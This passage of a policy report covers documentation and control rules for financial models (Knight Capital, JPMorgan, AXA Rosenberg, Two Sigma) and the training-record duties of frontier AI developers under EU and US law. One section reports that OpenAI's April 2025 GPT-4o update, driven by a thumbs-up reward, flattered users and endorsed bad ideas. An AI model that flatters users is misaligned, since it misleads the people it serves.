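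Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, thought disliking a few ideas was no reason to reject the rest of the proposal. Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter, conceded that parts of it "may have been a bridge too far" but saw value in its risk controls.

Under the new approach in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. According to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), published by the futures industry association FIA, the CFTC drew on extensive discussions with FIA members and other market participants.

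Behnam, who opposed the principles, complained that they were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages of rules in Regulation AT, and required nothing new of exchanges. Quintenz supported the principles but also believed that every exchange already had such controls. Since a supporter and an opponent both expected little change, the principles probably made little difference.

Exchanges have some advantages over a government agency in this role, because they see every order as it arrives and can react quickly. In the fall of 2019, the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold, and the exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. But an exchange doesn't see the software behind a firm's orders. In 2016 the CFTC noted that two large exchange groups required firms with direct connections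 to keep their order records for five years. Those records show what an algorithm did, but not who changed it or why.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

Regulation AT mainly addressed malfunctions, while the SEC was worried about software that works as intended but against the customer's interests. Suppose a broker earns money on every trade, and its app uses a model to choose which alerts to send. If the developers trained the model to maximize trading, customers will get the alerts that make them trade most, whether or not the trades are good for them. A test for errors would find nothing wrong, but a training record that included the target would show the problem, as with the Earnest model.

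The SEC voted 3–2 on July 26, 2023, to propose its rule (Powell, 2023). The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), would have required brokers and advisers to find conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, and to eliminate them or neutralize their effect. Firms would also have had to evaluate each covered technology, test it before first use, before any material modification and periodically after that, and review their written policies every year.

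A firm would have had to list its covered technologies and the dates when it first used, materially modified and tested each one. It would also have had to record the conflicts of interest it found, how it dealt with them, and each time it altered, overrode or disabled a technology, with the reason. It wouldn't have had to keep the training data, which matter less for finding conflicts than the model's target does.

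The definition of a covered technology was broad. It included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" (Shufirm, *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*) used to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investors' behavior or outcomes (Deloitte). Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* lists both neural networks and lookup tables among the technologies covered. The proposal applied only if a firm used the technology in an "investor interaction", but this term also covered a broad range of communications and actions (Willkie).

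The proposal would probably have covered a spreadsheet that suggests how much to invest in stocks at each age. A small advisory firm would then have had to evaluate, test and document the spreadsheet, even if the firm earned the same fee whatever the customer bought. Dechert also contrasts the proposal with the usual approach to conflicts of interest, which centers on disclosure. But disclosure works poorly for the alert model, because a customer who reads that the app "may encourage trading" still can't tell which alerts are in their interest.

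The SEC could have limited the testing and record-keeping requirements to technologies whose targets or inputs include the firm's revenue or something closely tied to it, such as trading frequency. That would have covered the alert model and left out most spreadsheets. Firms would still have argued over what is closely tied to revenue, but for far fewer technologies.

On June 12, 2025, under a new chair, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others. Any future rule on the subject would need a new proposal, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* notes that most observers already doubted the current commissioners would adopt these rules. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* connects the withdrawal to the Trump administration's wider overhaul of regulation.

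The SEC dropped this proposal and 13 others on the same day, so the withdrawal reveals little about its view of this one. The proposal's breadth made it easy to abandon, but the change of leadership probably decided the outcome, since opponents had been only one vote short of blocking it in 2023. Access to records was a minor issue because the SEC could already examine the files of brokers and advisers. The recordkeeping duties existed mainly to support the duty to remove conflicts, and were dropped with it.

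### What remained in force

Stockbrokers must still follow the SEC's 2010 market access rule. A broker that trades directly on an exchange, or lets customers do so through its connection, must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set financial limits. It must keep a written description of these controls and review them every year. A broker that relies on a vendor's technology may use appropriate diligence to check that the controls meet the rule. The CFTC later proposed a similar approach for vendors' trading software. The SEC's rule doesn't require a history of the algorithm that produced the orders.

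The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, comes closer to covering development. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests effective practices for assessing risk, developing and testing code, running trading systems and involving compliance staff. Those practices are optional, but FINRA's general rule on supervision is binding. A broker that lets developers change live code without testing or approval would struggle to show that it supervised them properly.

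FINRA also regulates some developers themselves. Under FINRA's 2016 notice *SEC Approves Rule to Require Registration of Associated Persons*, certain developers have had to register as securities traders since January 30, 2017. National Law Review's *FINRA Releases Notice Regarding the SEC’s Approval of Algorithmic Trading Developer Registration* (2016) says the duty applies to people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading strategy, and to those who supervise this work day to day. They must first pass an exam. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA Registration Requirement for Algo Traders*, FINRA intended the rule for people who know and are responsible for both the strategy and its technical implementation, so a programmer who only codes someone else's strategy may not need to register.

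Registration makes it harder for a firm to claim that nobody was responsible for a faulty algorithm, and it doesn't require the firm to show its code to anyone. But a register of qualified people doesn't record which of them made a given change to the algorithm. FINRA's rules also don't apply to futures traders that aren't FINRA members, including many of the unregistered firms that the CFTC had wanted to cover. At those firms, whether anyone can still find the version that failed and the last change to it depends largely on the firm's own procedures.

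## What the records showed when models failed

Investigators have examined four failures in enough detail to show what each firm had and had not recorded. The fault at Knight Capital was in software that routed orders, not in a model that makes estimates. But Knight made its mistake while installing a new version, which every firm that retrains a model also has to do.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

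Knight was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its software split each customer order into smaller orders and sent these to exchanges until it had traded all the shares the customer wanted. Knight stopped using one function of this software, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the code that counted completed shares to another part of the software. If anyone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending orders without stopping, but nobody tested it because nobody used it.

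According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight began installing new code on July 27, 2012, for a stock exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

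On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares that no customer had ordered and lost more than $460 million.

During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, presumably because they suspected the latest change. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still present on those servers too. An ordinary change log might have misled the staff further. If the technician had written "new code installed on all servers", the entry would have recorded what the technician meant to do. A server-generated list of the version running on each machine would have shown that one server differed from the other seven.

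Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that named the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had no limit that could automatically stop the trading. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in about one second. Even an enforced $100 million limit would have stopped the trading after roughly 40 seconds, at a cost of perhaps $7 million.

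The SEC thought that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. A second technician would still have had to do the check, but a written rule makes it more likely that somebody does it in a busy week. Better records could also have shortened the failure, because staff who knew which server was different could have disconnected it.

The SEC also found that poor documentation had weakened Knight's earlier reviews. For about a year, the description of risk controls that Knight kept under the market access rule was incomplete and partly wrong, and reviewers had to spend a lot of time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. A complete description might have led someone to ask why the order software had so few controls. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action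 under the rule.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's failure developed over months, and the bank had far more paperwork. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The CIO measured the risk with value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% standard, so it expected losses to exceed the estimate on about one trading day in 20.

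In January 2012, the value-at-risk of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) was above its limit of $95 million. The CIO's analysts argued that the existing model overstated the risk, and the bank adopted a new one late that month. Measured risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was the same. A March 2013 Senate report, quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013), describes the new model as "hurriedly adopted" while the CIO was over its limit.

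Part of the reason was apparently a spreadsheet error. To estimate how much prices moved, the developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values. According to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, which draws on the bank's own task-force report, the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead. This halved every movement that went into the estimate. For example, if a price rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would calculate a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105).

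The task force reported in January 2013 that the bank's independent review group had approved the model after only limited testing against past results. It also reported that the group knew staff calculated the figures by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. The group approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate this work, but the CIO never finished doing so. The task force thought pressure to approve the model quickly may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws. The Senate investigators added that the model's developer also operated it and had built it at the request of the portfolio's manager, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

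So JPMorgan had records of the breached limits and the model's approval, and a list of known weaknesses. It also had a second risk measure, which indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager at the CIO dismissed it. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The faulty model explains only part of this loss, because it allowed more risk but didn't choose the trades or move the market. The portfolio's net size tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. In Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), an analyst thought it possible that the traders took bigger positions because the new model allowed them to. The traders made many of their decisions for other reasons, including to defend positions that were already losing money.

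In May the bank went back to the old model. For the first quarter of 2012, the old model gave a value-at-risk of $129 million where the new one had given $67 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. For the first quarter of 2011, both models gave $60 million, so a validator who compared them only on the 2011 portfolio would have found no problem. The comparison had to use the latest positions, and someone should have asked for an explanation of a gap that wide before approving the new model.

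Longer documents probably wouldn't have helped JPMorgan much. The reviewers had already noticed several of the flaws and could have rejected the model because of them. An independent recalculation of a few figures would probably have caught the division error. JPMorgan's own *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the CIO's "judgment, execution and escalation" as poor. The bank later paid American and British regulators about $1 billion in penalties, for failings that went far beyond the model.

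The episode also raises doubts about the 2011 guidance on bank models, which was nine months old when the CIO switched models. The guidance called for reviewers with enough influence to stop a bad model from being used. JPMorgan's reviewers were formally independent, but the business whose model they were reviewing needed a lower risk figure within days.

### AXA Rosenberg's scaling error

AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager, used a computer model to choose shares for its clients, largely without human decisions. One part of the model estimated the risk of each investment, including risks shared by a whole industry or country. Another part, the optimizer, weighed these risks against expected profits and recommended a portfolio.

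In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. Some of its components sent figures to the optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, so the optimizer had to convert them. Two programmers made an error that left some figures unconverted. A risk of 4%, sent as 0.04, would look like 0.04%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimizer therefore gave shared risks almost no weight, and clients ended up with too much money in certain industries.

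According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm's simulations before the launch didn't reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the programmers' code. An employee finally found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its intended replacement. The 2011 guidance recommends the same kind of comparison between a bank's old and new models.

The employee presented the finding in a meeting, described it in an email and proposed fixing it at once. The firm's co-founder and chairman, Barr Rosenberg, refused. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) recounts that he told the others to keep quiet and wait for the next version of the risk model. Only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code.

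Clients were already complaining about poor results, which the firm blamed on market volatility. The complaints had led a team in London to test the model, and the team was getting close to finding the cause. In September, employees who knew about the error admitted it to the London team.

On September 24 the firm's investment committee approved a change that fixed the error in American portfolios, but some members didn't know about the error or that the change would correct it. The firm fixed the remaining portfolios in late October and early November. The global chief executive didn't learn of the error until late November, and clients didn't learn of it until April 2010.

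European rules require a change log for trading algorithms, but the log doesn't have to give reasons. A complete log of that kind could still have left out the one fact that clients needed in this case. If the log had also required a reason for each change, someone would have had to either disclose the error or write something false. People do lie in records, but a false entry is risky for its author, and several employees in this case seem to have been reluctant to hide the truth.

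The firm also had a written policy requiring staff to report to senior managers any breakdown of internal controls that cost at least $25,000. The error cost clients about $217 million, more than 8,000 times that amount, so the policy's wording was not plausibly to blame.

A better record could have shortened the concealment, but an independent check of the code in 2007 would have prevented far more harm. The error affected American portfolios for about 29 months, and managers knew about it for only the last three. If losses had built up evenly, about a tenth would have come after the discovery. This is only a rough guide, because losses don't build up evenly, particularly through the 2008 financial crisis.

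The firm repaid the $217 million to 608 client portfolios and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and was barred from the industry. Stempel (2011), in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*, reported that investors who sued received another $65 million and that the firm's assets under management fell from about $70 billion to $29 billion in 18 months, partly because clients left over the error. As part of its settlement with the SEC, the firm hired a consultant to review, among other things, how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

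To repay clients, outside economists had to estimate, month by month, how much extra risk each portfolio had taken and what that risk had cost. They couldn't have divided the money fairly without the portfolios' old records.

### Two Sigma's changed parameters

Researchers at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, built models that forecast share prices. The firm approved each model before using it, but kept the parameters of some models in a database that many employees could edit. In January 2025, the SEC found that the firm's employees had recognized this weakness by March 2019 and that the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules.

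By then an employee had allegedly exploited the weakness. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (September 2025) names the employee as Jian Wu. The SEC alleges that he secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had presented the models as producing new forecasts, but after the changes they effectively copied those of other Two Sigma models.

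Copying can do harm even if the original forecast is good. Suppose a firm has two models that it believes are independent, and invests $10 million in the share that each one ranks highest. If someone has secretly made the second model copy the first, the firm puts $20 million into a single share, thinking that two separate methods support the choice. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes altered how much and how often Two Sigma traded, and cost certain clients at least $165 million. The firm repaid them.

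Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu also tested the models on data that gave a misleading picture of their performance, and received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. When the firm began to uncover the changes, Wu allegedly altered the parameters again to hide them. Wu was a fugitive when the charges became public, and no court had ruled on them.

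Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support his complaint about controls. His claim about other researchers matters more to his defense, because it is harder to call a change fraudulent if other researchers commonly made similar ones. A full history of edits to the database could help settle that claim by showing how often others changed approved models and whether they told anyone.

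A simple control that stopped researchers from editing approved models would probably have prevented this failure, because Wu would have had to submit each change for approval. The firm could also have shortened the failure from 21 months to about a day by saving a record of each model's parameters on approval and having a program compare it every night with the parameters in use. A written policy against unapproved changes would have helped much less, since the alleged offender would have known about it and ignored it.

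### Records that people write and records that systems generate

Only a person can write some of the entries in the loan-default model's record, such as the reason for leaving out the payment-holiday loans. A computer can generate others, including the code version, the settings and the time of each change. A person may forget an entry, write it months later or make it sound better than the truth. An automated system records what happened every time, provided somebody set it up to do so, but it can't record the reasons.

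A system-generated record is still poor evidence if the person under investigation can edit it. Firms can prevent this by giving a different team control of the log, using storage that doesn't allow changes, and calculating a fingerprint of the log, which is a short number that depends on everything in it. For example, if a log contains the parameter values 12, 30 and 45, a firm could take each value in turn, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new value and keep the last two digits.

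| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 92 |

Changing the first value from 12 to 13 changes every later fingerprint. If a colleague in another department has noted that the last one was 43, the change is easy to detect. Without the colleague's copy, the person who altered the log could hide the change by recalculating all the fingerprints. Real systems use much longer fingerprints and a formula that makes it infeasible to find a different log with the same result.

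This method requires few resources and works for parameters, training data and test results. It would have been most useful at Two Sigma, where the alleged changes were secret. At Knight, fingerprinting the software on each server would have shown that the eighth server's software differed from the others'. The fingerprints would not have needed protection against tampering, because nobody was trying to hide anything.

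A protected record can be genuine and still misleading. If Wu did test the models on unsuitable data, the fingerprints would prove only that nobody had altered the results afterwards. At JPMorgan, a protected log would have preserved a wrong formula and a genuine approval. A second person has to examine the work itself, and to do that they need the written part of the record, which gives the purpose of each test and the reason for each choice.

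Automatic records also grow very quickly. Knight's staff did not act on 97 automatic emails that arrived in time and named the faulty function. At a firm where researchers often changed models without approval, as Wu says they did at Two Sigma, a nightly comparison would produce so many alerts that people might ignore those too. A firm should therefore reduce unapproved changes to a small number before it relies on alerts to catch dishonest changes.

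### Whether documentation or controls prevent failures

All four firms had some recorded evidence of trouble before it was too late. Supporters of documentation duties argue that writing things down makes people more careful and exposes mistakes before they do damage. Skeptics reply that only controls, such as order limits and restricted access, stop a failure, while records help to explain it afterwards. If the skeptics were right, the firms should have had little such evidence in time.

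| Firm | Early warning | Why it didn't help | Time until the problem stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Automated emails from 8:01 a.m. | Staff didn't read them | A little over two hours |
| JPMorgan | Weaknesses noted in the review of the model, January 2012 | The reviewers approved the model anyway | More than three months |
| AXA Rosenberg | An employee's report, June 2009 | The chairman ordered silence | Three months for American portfolios, over four for others |
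| Two Sigma | Staff concerns about the database, by March 2019 | The firm left it open | More than four years |

The warnings at Knight and Two Sigma came before any loss. At JPMorgan the warning came before most of the loss, and at AxA Rosenberg it probably came after most of the damage was done. So records can help before a loss, contrary to what skeptics claim. But the table also weakens the case for documentation, because no warning in the four cases was enough by itself to make anyone act in time.

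Controls work even when nobody notices a problem or has the courage to report it. A limit on Knight's positions would have blocked orders whether or not anyone had read the emails, and Two Sigma could have closed its database in 2019 without knowing who might misuse it. For failures that happen within minutes, or that somebody is trying to hide, a written document can probably only supplement controls.

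The JPMorgan case is the main argument against relying on controls alone. The CIO's value-at-risk limit worked in that it showed the portfolio was too risky, but the bank then changed the model that measured the risk. A limit based on a model is only as reliable as the model, and the only way to protect it is to have someone independent examine the new version, with a good record of what changed and why. The European rule requiring banks to get permission for large changes to a capital model addresses this weakness.

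Records seem to be most effective when they automatically determine what can happen next. A system can block new code from being used until a second person has confirmed the version on every server. A bank can keep the old risk limit in force until validators have signed an explanation of how the new model differs from the old one. These records require little writing, and they would be more useful than a longer description of the model in a file that nobody has to open.

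Even this arrangement depends on the people who sign off. AXA Rosenberg's committee approved a change without knowing what it was for, and JPMorgan's reviewers signed off under pressure. Requiring a reason for each change makes deception harder, and letting validators report to the board makes pressure easier to resist, but a determined chairman can probably get around both safeguards for a while. An anonymous way to report errors would have done the most to help the employee who found the scaling error. AXA Rosenberg had to introduce one after its settlement.

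Firms with limited money should probably spend it first on hard limits and restricted access, then on automatic records of versions and changes, and last on longer written documentation. Written reasons should still rank near the top for any model that sets a limit, since JPMorgan's managers could not have learned from an automatic record why measured risk had halved. The order would be different for credit decisions, because unfairly refusing an applicant rarely triggers a limit.

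### The failures that never became public

These four cases can show how records fail but not how often, because they are a poor sample of model failures. They became public because the losses were huge or because the firm or an employee had allegedly broken the law. Like the public enforcement orders against banks, they leave out the failures that good records prevented and the firms that had bad records but were lucky.

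In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data from a weekend exercise to quote prices on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The details of this smaller failure are public only because Knight lost far more ten months later.

The official accounts were also written with hindsight. One more check would have saved Knight, but in July 2012 the missing server was one of many things that could have gone wrong, and checking them all would have taken time and money. In a settled order, the firm also neither admits nor denies the findings, so no court tests the SEC's view of what would have prevented the loss.

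None of the four failures came from retraining a machine-learning model, and no public enforcement case from 2025 or 2026 appears to be about retraining. The charges over Two Sigma's models are the closest recent example, because they concern changes to the parameters of models already in use. Retraining also replaces parameters, but a firm does it openly and with approval. A nightly comparison with the approved version would therefore not catch a badly retrained model, because that model would be the approved version.

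The lack of cases doesn't show that retraining is safe. A retrained model is more likely to get slightly worse than to lose $10 million a minute, and a slow loss is easy to blame on the market. AXA Rosenberg gave its clients that explanation for months, and discovered the real cause only when an employee ran two versions of the model side by side.

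## What frontier developers must record or disclose about training

Retraining has already caused a public failure at a frontier developer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The new version had seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests and a trial with users looked good.

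The reward is part of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever behavior scores well. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The amounts of data and compute (the number of calculations) provide some information about pretraining, but a new reward can change a model's behavior while hardly changing either total. To explain the GPT-4o update, a record would have to cover rewards, corrections made during training, and later updates.

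### The EU's technical file

None of the duties described here applied in April 2025. The EU's took effect first, in August of that year, under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which is separate from its rules on credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must prepare technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and keep it up to date. On request, the developer must give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

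The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The developer must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and where it got the data and how it selected and cleaned them. It must also give the compute, training time and energy used. The documentation must state "what the model is designed to optimise for", which is the most important item for the GPT-4o case because it covers rewards. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also describe in detail any adaptations, such as alignment and fine-tuning.

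Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the code, turns Annex XI into a questionnaire with suggested lengths for the answers and specifies who may see each one.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps, methods and what the model optimizes for (400 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
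| How and why the developer made key design choices (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleaning and processing of the data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one | No |
| Compute used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
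| Training time | In days and chip-days | A range | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI could have explained its new thumbs-up reward in two or three sentences. But a developer has only 400 words to describe the entire training process of a model that may have many rewards, so it has to decide which ones are important enough to mention. OpenAI might well have left this one out, since it didn't expect the reward to cause trouble.

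A European bank that rented the model would learn roughly where the data came from and how the developer cleaned them, but nothing about the rewards. The bank could ask for more if it needed the information to understand the model's limits or to comply with the act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) gives developers 14 days to answer such requests in normal circumstances, subject to trade-secret protections.

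The developer must update the file for relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep the old files until ten years after the model's release. Ten years is long by the standards of finance, but the requirement covers only the descriptions. Neither Annex XI nor the form requires the developer to keep the training data, the code or the program that calculated the rewards. The form also has no entry for the person who approved the training.

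The form calls for proof of the model's identity, if available. For a downloadable model, this can be a fingerprint of the file, but for an online service a web address is enough, even though it can't show which version gave a particular answer.

Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare this file. They still have to publish a summary of their training data.

### The public summary of training data

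Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has developers describe each type of content in general terms and choose a size range for it. For text, the highest range is anything above 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), so a reader can't tell whether a developer has doubled its text from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens.

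The template is more useful on sources. Developers list large public datasets and the web domains from which they took the most content, and say whether they used data from their own users. They must update the summary every six months if they train the model on more data, or sooner if the new data make a material difference.

If GPT-4o's summary had been up to date, it might have shown that OpenAI trained on user feedback, but not that the feedback had become a reward or how much the reward counted. The developer can also leave "dynamic datasets" out of its size estimate, and ratings that arrive every day might qualify. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary is for people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders. It was never meant to explain a model's behavior.

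### Reports on the riskiest models

For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds a Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The Code allows a short delay if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions.

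The report describes the training method and data only at a high level, but covers safety in much more detail. The developer must justify why it considers the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which this justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe every safety measure, including any applied during training, and the limitations of each. The nearest equivalent at our bank is the validation report on the loan-default model, except that the developer does not write that one.

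The developer must also specify the behavior it wants. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, lists the specification's contents, such as the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. A specification helps an investigator recognize a fault, but not find its cause. For example, the new reward taught GPT-4o to flatter users even though this was already against OpenAI's published specification.

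A developer must update the report if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined its safety justification. One example the code gives is further post-training, meaning any training after pretraining. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed.

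Each update comes with a dated changelog that gives a version number and explains how and why the developer changed the report. Unlike a trading firm's change log, it doesn't have to cover changes to the model. If a developer retrained its model five times but updated the report once, a single changelog entry could be enough.

Flattery might not have triggered an update, because OpenAI could have argued that a flattering model was annoying but posed no systemic risk, although the code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The ordinary technical file would still have needed a new version.

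### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, request access to the source code, and have a developer restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines, including for supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for credit-scoring systems, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million.

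Models on the market before August 2025 get another year (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers that don't sign the code must still follow the law and show the Commission by other means that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI Office must request the technical file before it can read it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items, so the office could not discover a missing file until it had a reason to look. A bank supervisor in the euro area, by contrast, receives documents with every notice of a changed capital model.

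### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

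SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain how they trained a model. The act mentions reinforcement learning only in its rule for counting the calculations used in training. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 calculations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold of 10^26, so the act applies. The company therefore has to know how many calculations it used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to tell the state what behavior it rewarded.

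The act lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. The effect of these rules will depend largely on how strictly California applies them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 2013, has required developers of any size to publish a summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. The summary covers 12 points, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points in general ranges, any copyrighted or personal material, any cleaning of the data, and when the developer collected and first used it.

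Developers must publish this documentation before each new release or substantial modification. AB 2013 expressly counts retraining or fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system performs, so it is clearer about retraining than the American guidance on bank models was. But the law covers only data, so the summary would include the GPT-4o ratings as a type of data but not the decision to turn them into a reward. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

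New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The original RAISE Act would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The amended act appears to have dropped this requirement, which was the part closest to a financial training record. However, the amendments put a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that investigated the Apple Card. The department's staff have experience reading a company's model files, though the act doesn't provide them with a training record.

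### The federal bills and preemption

In early December 2026, three main proposals on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The version introduced in July, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would have required model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also borrowed an idea from finance: the Government Accountability Office would have reported each year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry,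 according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in regulating development itself. The government could require a developer to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development" of those models. It could also require meaningful human oversight. An inspector could hardly check such limits without records of the training runs, so the bill might create a need for these records without specifying what they must contain. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of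 this would take effect only after 18 months.

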